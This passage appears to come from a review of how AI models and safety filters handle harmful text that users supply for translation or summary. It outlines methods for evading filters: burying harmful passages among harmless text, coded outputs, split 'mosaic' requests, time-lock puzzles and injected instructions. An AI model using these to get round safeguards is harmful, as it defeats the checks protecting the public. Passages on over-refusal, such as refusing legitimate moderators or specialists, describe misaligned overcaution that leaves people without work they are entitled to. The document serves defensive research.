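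Refusals learned on one task also carried over to others. After Llama 2 was trained on 500 refusals to summarise, it still carried out the other four tasks on 38% of harmful documents. When it was trained on any other single task, the rate was between 54% and 62%. Fu and colleagues conclude that a developer should start with summarisation, the task that their earlier study found least protected.

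The results for Llama 1 are less clear. Summary was the worst task to train on with 500 refusals, and the best only with 2,000. Each average also excludes the task used in training, so the figures for summary omit the task that may be hardest to protect. The carry-over between tasks is still well supported, and it makes exempt and protected tasks harder to separate strictly through training.

This method counts refusing to summarise a harmful document as a success. In the paper's example, the trained model declines to summarise a guide to breaking into a building. A police officer or locksmith might reasonably want that summary, and Maskey and colleagues would count the refusal as a mistake.

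### Reasoning about written rules

A model that checks a text needs a standard to check it against. Chu and colleagues suggest a model could look up a professional code of conduct before translating. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, the method behind o1's refusal of the encoded question, trains a model on the company's rules so that it can recall and apply them without looking them up.

As OpenAI describes it, the developer starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Software puts the rules for the relevant subject in front of each training prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and a reply. A second model, which can also see the rules, discards poor examples. The software then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the first model on the remaining examples, so it learns to produce the same reasoning without seeing the rules.

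The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The reward comes from the same judge, which is given the rules. In the version used for o1 and o3, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on harmful prompts with jailbreaks and on the safe prompts in XSTest. Of the four models, o1 best combined resisting the jailbreaks with answering the safe prompts. This is better evidence than a fall in harmful replies alone, because a model that simply refused more often would have answered fewer of the safe prompts.

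Ambiguous requests remained a weakness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows o3 responding to two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 supplied detailed figures when the question was phrased like an engineering problem and refused when it asked for the same information more bluntly. It had reasoned about the rules before refusing, but its decision still depended on how the request sounded.

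### Rewarding a safe reply

Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, changed the reward so that it depends on what the reply contains. They call the method *safe completions*. For each reply, one model scores safety, *s*, and another scores helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

A serious violation of the rules makes *s* zero, so the reply gets no reward however helpful it is. A minor violation only reduces the reward. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative.

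Suppose someone asks how car thieves usually work. With invented scores, a detailed guide might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might get *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, also for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods might get *h* = 0.7 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.7. The older reward limited the model to the guide or the refusal, but under the new one the overview scores highest.

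OpenAI rewrote its rules on wrongdoing so that the model judges whether its reply would materially lower the barrier to committing a crime, rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for one. One part still depends on the user. If someone states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that it would normally give.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared two similar models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

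| Kind of prompt | Controlled comparison | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Ambiguous | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 points safer, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful on a scale of 1 to 4 | 10 points safer, more helpful |

The gain on ambiguous prompts matters most because o3 was weakest there and the gain also appeared in the controlled comparison. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts means less. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and a concrete alternative 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by adding suggestions to its refusals. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, the new training made the model in the controlled comparison slightly less safe, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

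Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated scores. In the controlled comparison, they judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

The new models' unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to biology prompts, 14.7% could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The biology test had 620 prompts, and GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe replies overall, so its percentage is based on fewer replies.

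### Why translation is harder than answering

Safe completions work best when a useful partial answer exists, as it does for a question about car theft. A translation that leaves out the dangerous details is no longer faithful. If the rules forbid the full translation, the model can describe the text in general terms or suggest something else. If they allow it, *s* is 1 and the full translation earns the highest reward. The same training can therefore produce a model that translates almost everything or one that refuses many requests, depending on the rules for text that users supply.

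GPT-5.2 is a partial test of this approach. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the model's safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's, yet more than a third of GPT-5.2's responses were harmful in the main test by Chu and colleagues. Safe-completion training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will withhold harmful text that a user supplies.

Offering an alternative can also cause harm. In a sample of responses, Chu and colleagues' annotators found that some models declined to translate a passage but then offered a "more polite" version that was still harmful. Others refused to write a story but offered a harmful summary of it. The researchers suspect that the models learned this because human raters preferred alternatives to plain refusals. The safety score in the newer reward should discourage harmful alternatives, but a harmless one can still mislead. For example,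 a moderator who receives a toned-down translation of a threat may leave the threat online.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a smaller change by steering a model towards explaining its refusals and suggesting alternatives. The method is meant to preserve the model's decisions about what to refuse. This would make correct refusals more useful, but a user whose legitimate translation request was refused would still not get the translation.

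### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI now uses safe completion as a main measure of its models' behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often replies and actions stay within the rules on difficult conversations drawn from real use. The tests leave out the public product's filters. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. It also handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer needless warnings.

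Some of these tests involve conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. Astra improved on all of them. The card also reports that Astra's failure rate on attacks that hide instructions in third-party material was 0.21%, compared with 3.77% for its predecessor. These attacks matter for any model that has to read a text before judging it.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 likewise has separate tests for harmful, benign and ambiguous requests. Refusing malicious requests more reliably can still make a model less useful, as Anthropic found when it tested Claude Sonnet 5 on security-related coding.

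Astra's results make it plausible that current models would judge carried text better than the six models in the safety-check experiment, but they don't prove it, because the published figures aren't broken down by task frame. A model could do very well on ambiguous questions and still translate text it should refuse, or refuse text it should translate.

### One passage, two senders

Suppose a post in Polish urges readers to burn down a clinic and briefly explains how to start the fire. A moderator and a would-be arsonist, neither of whom reads Polish, each paste the post into a model and ask for an English translation, with no other information. The moderator needs to know what the post says, while the arsonist wants the method. No study has tested this pair of requests, but the designs suggest what each sender would get.

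| Design | Reply to both senders | Result for the moderator | Result for the arsonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task exemption for translation | Full translation | Can act on the post | Gets the method |
| Safety check first | Probably a refusal | Has to find another translator | Gets nothing |
| Refusal training across tasks | Usually a refusal | Has to find another translator | Usually gets nothing |
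| Reasoning about written rules | Full translation if the rules allow it, otherwise a refusal | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |
| Safe completions | Full translation if the rules allow it, otherwise perhaps a general description | Can probably remove the post either way | Gets the method only if the rules allow it |

A general description would be a good compromise here. A moderator who reads "This post calls for an arson attack and includes instructions" knows enough to take the post down, and the description gives an arsonist very little. It would be less useful to a prosecutor, who needs the exact words.

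A model that judges content could translate the post in full if it contained only insults, but refuse if it contained a detailed protocol for a dangerous pathogen. A task exemption would cover both requests because both are translation, so judging the content is an improvement when the danger depends on the passage.

Judging the content and the output doesn't help when the danger depends on who sends the request. A model's reply depends on the text it receives, including any standing instructions and earlier messages. If all of that is the same for two people, they have the same chance of getting a full translation. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the two might get different replies, but not because of who they are.

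Randomness may even help the arsonist more than a moderation system. If a model translates the post 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one translation, while a moderation system that sends each post once has a 30% chance.

To treat the moderator and the arsonist differently, the model needs information that distinguishes them. The moderator could explain their job, but the arsonist can type the same explanation. An instruction from the moderator's employer is harder to copy if only the employer can write it. Account history can also help. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, and a separate safeguard combines warning signs across conversations. But a new account has no history, and a moderator who pastes in hundreds of violent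 posts a week could look more suspicious than an arsonist who pastes in one.

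## What can filters and deployment limits add?

Filters around a model can catch harmful text that the model lets through, and Anthropic has built one for weapons-related requests that blocks only about one in 2,000 ordinary queries. But a filter whose only input is the conversation is no better than the model at distinguishing a moderator from an arsonist posing as one. The company that runs an application can do more to address this problem, because it decides who gets access, which instructions they can use and what form the output takes.

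### What a filter can compare

An input filter reads the prompt, an output filter reads the reply, and an exchange filter reads both together. The difference matters most for tasks that transform a text. The table shows the information available to each filter in three cases where a user asks for a French translation.

| What happens | Input filter reads | Output filter reads | Exchange filter reads |
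|---|---|---|---|
| The text is a question about arson, and the model translates it | The question | The question in French | The question, then the same question in French |
| The text is a question about arson, and the model answers it | The question | A method in French | The question, then a method that was not in it |
| The text is an arson method, and the model translates it | The method | The method in French | The method, then the same method in French |

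An input filter can't distinguish cases where the model will translate the question from cases where it will answer it, because the prompt is the same. If the output is an arson method in French, an output filter can't determine whether the user or the model supplied the method. Only an exchange filter, which checks the prompt and output together, has enough information to separate all three cases, and so to enforce a rule like OpenAI's, which lets a model transform the user's text but not add to it.

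No published exchange filter seems to do this yet. Anthropic trained its version to recognise weapons-related content, whoever supplied it. An exchange filter also leaves open whether to allow a faithful translation of a dangerous text, which is a policy question.

### Harmful passages in longer documents

Chu and colleagues tested four filters that read only the input: OpenAI's Moderation API, which was the classifier in their main study, and three versions of Llama Guard. They requested translations of the 94 hateful passages, first sending each one alone and then placing it among three harmless news passages of 250 to 350 words each. The filters checked the mixed documents either whole or in segments of up to 300 words, and human annotators judged the translations. The table gives the harmful response rate for GPT-5.2 behind each filter.

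| Filter | Passage alone | Mixed, checked whole | Mixed, checked in segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

With Llama Guard 3 in place, GPT-5.2 translated none of the hateful passages sent alone, but it translated 71 of the 94 surrounded by news. Having the filter check the text in segments cut that number to three, presumably because the hateful text again made up most of what was checked at once.

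With the same filter in place, Qwen3 translated 78.7% of the mixed passages, while Gemma and Llama 2 translated 9.6%. All the models received the same documents, so the filter must have let through at least the 74 that Qwen3 translated. The low rates for Gemma and Llama 2 were therefore mostly due to the models themselves.

The Moderation API did best, but Chu and colleagues had used that same tool to select the hateful test passages, so it was bound to flag them when they appeared alone. The mixed documents do test whether it can still detect them among harmless text, and it did well. But the test leaves out any hateful passage that the tool would have missed even on its own, so its real failure rate is probably higher.

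The experiment did not measure false alarms, because none of the documents was entirely harmless. Checking documents in segments probably increases false alarms, since each segment is another chance for a mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, and its mistakes were independent, it would block about 4% of harmless documents with four segments (1 − 0.99⁴) and 39% of those with fifty (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Fifty segments is about 15,000 words. A translation service could limit the effect of false alarms by withholding only the flagged segment.

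A hate filter would fail moderators for the same reason as the safety check in the prompt, so a filter has to target content that no user of the application should receive.

### Filters trained on written rules

Anthropic's filters have a narrower target. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. For chemical weapons, the blockedList covers obtaining restricted chemicals, producing agents and developing ways to release them. The allowed list includes household chemicals, school chemistry and vague general information about chemical weapons.

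A language model wrote example requests and replies for the items on both lists, and software then varied them, for instance by rewording or translating them. The researchers trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop a reply partway through. Because the training examples included translations, the classifiers should still flag a dangerous production method when it appears in another language. They would then block weapons instructions even if the model relaxed its refusals for translation tasks.

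The paper reports on two main systems, and its best results don't all belong to the same one.

The first was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break. It offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get answers to all ten of its weapons-related questions. About 183 of the participants were active, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. None of their 113 reports described a technique that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's consumer site, which made it useless as a product.

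The later system, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. No human red team attacked this system, so the paper doesn't show that one filter can be both convenient for ordinary users and resistant to determined human attackers.

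The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged most often. The practical system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from the MMLU exam set but 26% of those from the graduate-level science set GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. The heavy blocking of Claude Fable 5's biology answers in 2026 suggests that safeguards most users never noticed still hindered specialists.

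A filter can also fail because of the software around it. During the human test, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. In the automated tests, about 1.2% of attacks extracted something harmful before the classifier stopped the reply.

### Reading the request and the reply together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that got past the older design because neither the request nor the reply looked harmful on its own. They replaced the separate request and reply classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange as the reply is generated. This took 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

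The first saving came from using two stages, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and refers suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can be oversensitive because referring an exchange doesn't mean refusing it.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations that the guarded model computes anyway. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. When the probe refers an exchange, the system combines the two scores:

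final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious failures | Ordinary queries refused |
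|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic ran the final system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which overstates the improvement, because the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. These rates count false alarms and correct blocks together.

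The cost saving is large and well supported. The gain in security is less certain because serious failures were rare. The exchange classifier failed about half as often per attempt as the older design. If the two were equally secure and every attempt were an independent trial, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The campaigns also differed in the models they attacked, and the later ones changed some of the questions and rewards.

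People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and no one found a technique that worked on all eight questions. That is encouraging, but no one found such a technique during the two-stage system's public bounty programme either, and experts outside the programme then broke that system with considerable effort and automated tools.

Getting past a filter can make a model's answers worse. Two attacks that used such methods reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Someone without training would struggle to tell which answers were wrong.

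How much of this protection carries over to wrapped requests is unclear, because the attackers in both studies wanted the model's own knowledge, over many questions. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a process of 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success per step with an unguarded model. For the guarded one, they assume that an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and partial detail 40% of the time, which gives

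0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

If steps are independent, the drop from 0.95 to 0.77 per step makes success over 50 steps tens of thousands of times less likely. The researchers acknowledge that real steps aren't independent, and people can also ask follow-up questions. Translation is a bigger problem, because someone who already has a complete protocol in a language they can't read only needs to get it past the filter once.

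### Limits set by the company running the application

The company that runs an application can restrict it in ways that don't depend on judging each text. The case for most of these limits rests on argument rather than testing, because researchers have tested filters much more than deployment limits.

| Limit | Abuse it blocks | What it costs | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Changing the task, for example from translating to extending | Harmless requests that fit no template | Argument |
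| Verified users | Anonymous misuse | Delay, privacy, and access for people without an institution | Argument, though Anthropic already does this |
| Exemptions granted per application | Getting the exemption by typing "translate this" in a public chat | A review of each application, and no benefit for chat users | Argument |
| Output restricted to a label list | Obtaining any new text | Translation, summary and every other task that needs text | Proof for the amount of information, argument for the harm |
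| Weapons excluded from every exemption | Translating or summarising the most dangerous texts | False alarms for scientists and historians | Indirect evidence from Anthropic's filters |
| Monitoring across queries | Repeated attempts, and harm assembled from harmless pieces | Privacy, and suspicion of honest specialists | Argument, with a little indirect evidence |

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed case for templates. The company writes a list of permitted requests with blanks, such as a request to summarise an email from a named sender. Software matches what the user types to the nearest template and stores the user's details separately. If the replies also come from an approved list, staff can check every one in advance, but the system is then little more than a lookup table.

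A translation service can apply this idea only in part. It can keep the instruction fixed, but the text to be translated still changes with each request, and nobody can approve its translation in advance.

Templates and label lists work better together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user who can decide what the outputs mean needs only two permitted outputs to extract a forbidden answer, one bit at a time. A fixed template prevents the user from assigning those meanings, and a cap on queries limits how much information the user can extract.

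The same paper borrows rules from computer security that give every user, file and tool a level of trust. A tool accepts instructions only from its own level or above, and a trusted component may not read less trusted material directly. Applied strictly, these rules would stop a moderator's trusted system from reading an abusive post. Instead, a less trusted model can read the post and pass on only an item from an approved list, such as "threat". Instructions hidden in the post then never reach the part of the system that can delete accounts or send messages. This works well for labelling but not for translation, because a translation would carry the post's contents into the trusted system.

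Verifying users and granting exemptions per application are the limits that best distinguish the moderator from the arsonist who pastes in the same Polish post. The gate in SafeConstellations opens for any prompt that looks enough like a listed task. A company could instead turn the exemption on in its moderation tool and leave it off in its public chat, so that the model would treat the same prompt differently depending on where it was entered. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password would still get through. These limits would help a public translation service very little, because it is meant to serve people it doesn't know.

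Excluding weapons from every exemption would keep refusals in place for the texts where refusing to translate is easiest to defend. This requires a classifier to recognise those texts, and the classifier will make mistakes, including the 26% false-alarm rate on hard chemistry questions. The exclusion should also depend on what a text would enable someone to do rather than on its subject alone, so that it blocks a protocol for producing a poison gas but not a history of gas warfare.

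Monitoring addresses what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts, which resemble the split questions in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* except that the user requests each piece in a separate conversation. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, which rules out many beginners. Monitoring can connect conversations from one account, but it doesn't stop someone who spreads the requests over several accounts or companies.

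It may be more useful against people who keep trying until something works. Cunningham and colleagues counted attack attempts only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. That threshold is a hundred times the final system's refusal rate on ordinary traffic, so an account used for attacks might be easy to spot, although these participants had no reason to hide what they were doing.

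### What theory rules out

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, an output filter that judges meaning can't work at all, even on a single reply.

The proof assumes that a model can put its reply into any reversible code the user describes. It also assumes that a coded version of a forbidden text is just as forbidden, provided the user can decode it. Suppose a filter allows reply A and forbids reply B. A user could agree on a code with the model in which A stands for B. The filter can't distinguish an ordinary A from a coded B, so it must block A to be certain of blocking B. The same argument applies to every other allowed reply, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing.

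This rules out certainty, but a filter can still be useful if it is usually right. As the researchers acknowledge, attackers rarely know in advance what the forbidden reply would say, so they can't design a code that turns it into a particular innocent sentence. They would have to use something like encryption, which normally produces gibberish. A translation service could reject any output that isn't readable text in the requested language.

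The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the request and the reply together, because the request may reveal the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, though they expect such filters to remain vulnerable to mosaic prompts. They also apply Rice's theorem to prompts that contain computer programs. It shows that no general method can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property. Strictly, Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but checking real programs for malicious behaviour is hard too.

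Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that are weaker than the model they guard. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve. One kind starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes:

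*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, anyone can reach the answer, 16, by squaring ten times. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead calculate 6 × 10 = 60, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and work out 2⁴ = 16. With enormous primes and a large *t*, the puzzle's creator still finishes quickly, while everyone else has to do the squaring one step at a time.

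Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could use a puzzle that takes time to solve to hide a harmful instruction in a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem proves only that some model with this weakness exists, not that all models have it. The researchers had to design a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows what it finds, and they admit its behaviour is contrived. They also assume that time-lock puzzles are secure, that harmless prompts vary enough to hide something in, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals during use.

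A filter that is less capable than the model it protects can miss disguised requests, even when they don't involve puzzles. In the decryption tests on GPT-4o, Llama Guard made almost no difference when it checked only the encrypted input. A company that exempts decoding from refusals should therefore make sure that its filter checks the decoded text.

Another theorem covers output filters that read both the prompt and the answer, even those that run longer than the model. It assumes that no efficient check could reveal the output's harm. That assumption might one day fit a complicated business plan with hidden consequences, but it hardly fits a translated threat, which anyone who reads the language can recognise.

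Ball and colleagues conclude that filters that treat the model as a black box can't ensure safety on their own. Anthropic's final system only partly fits that description, since its probe reads the guarded model's activations. Ball and colleagues' proofs don't rule out that such a probe could work, but they don't show that it will.
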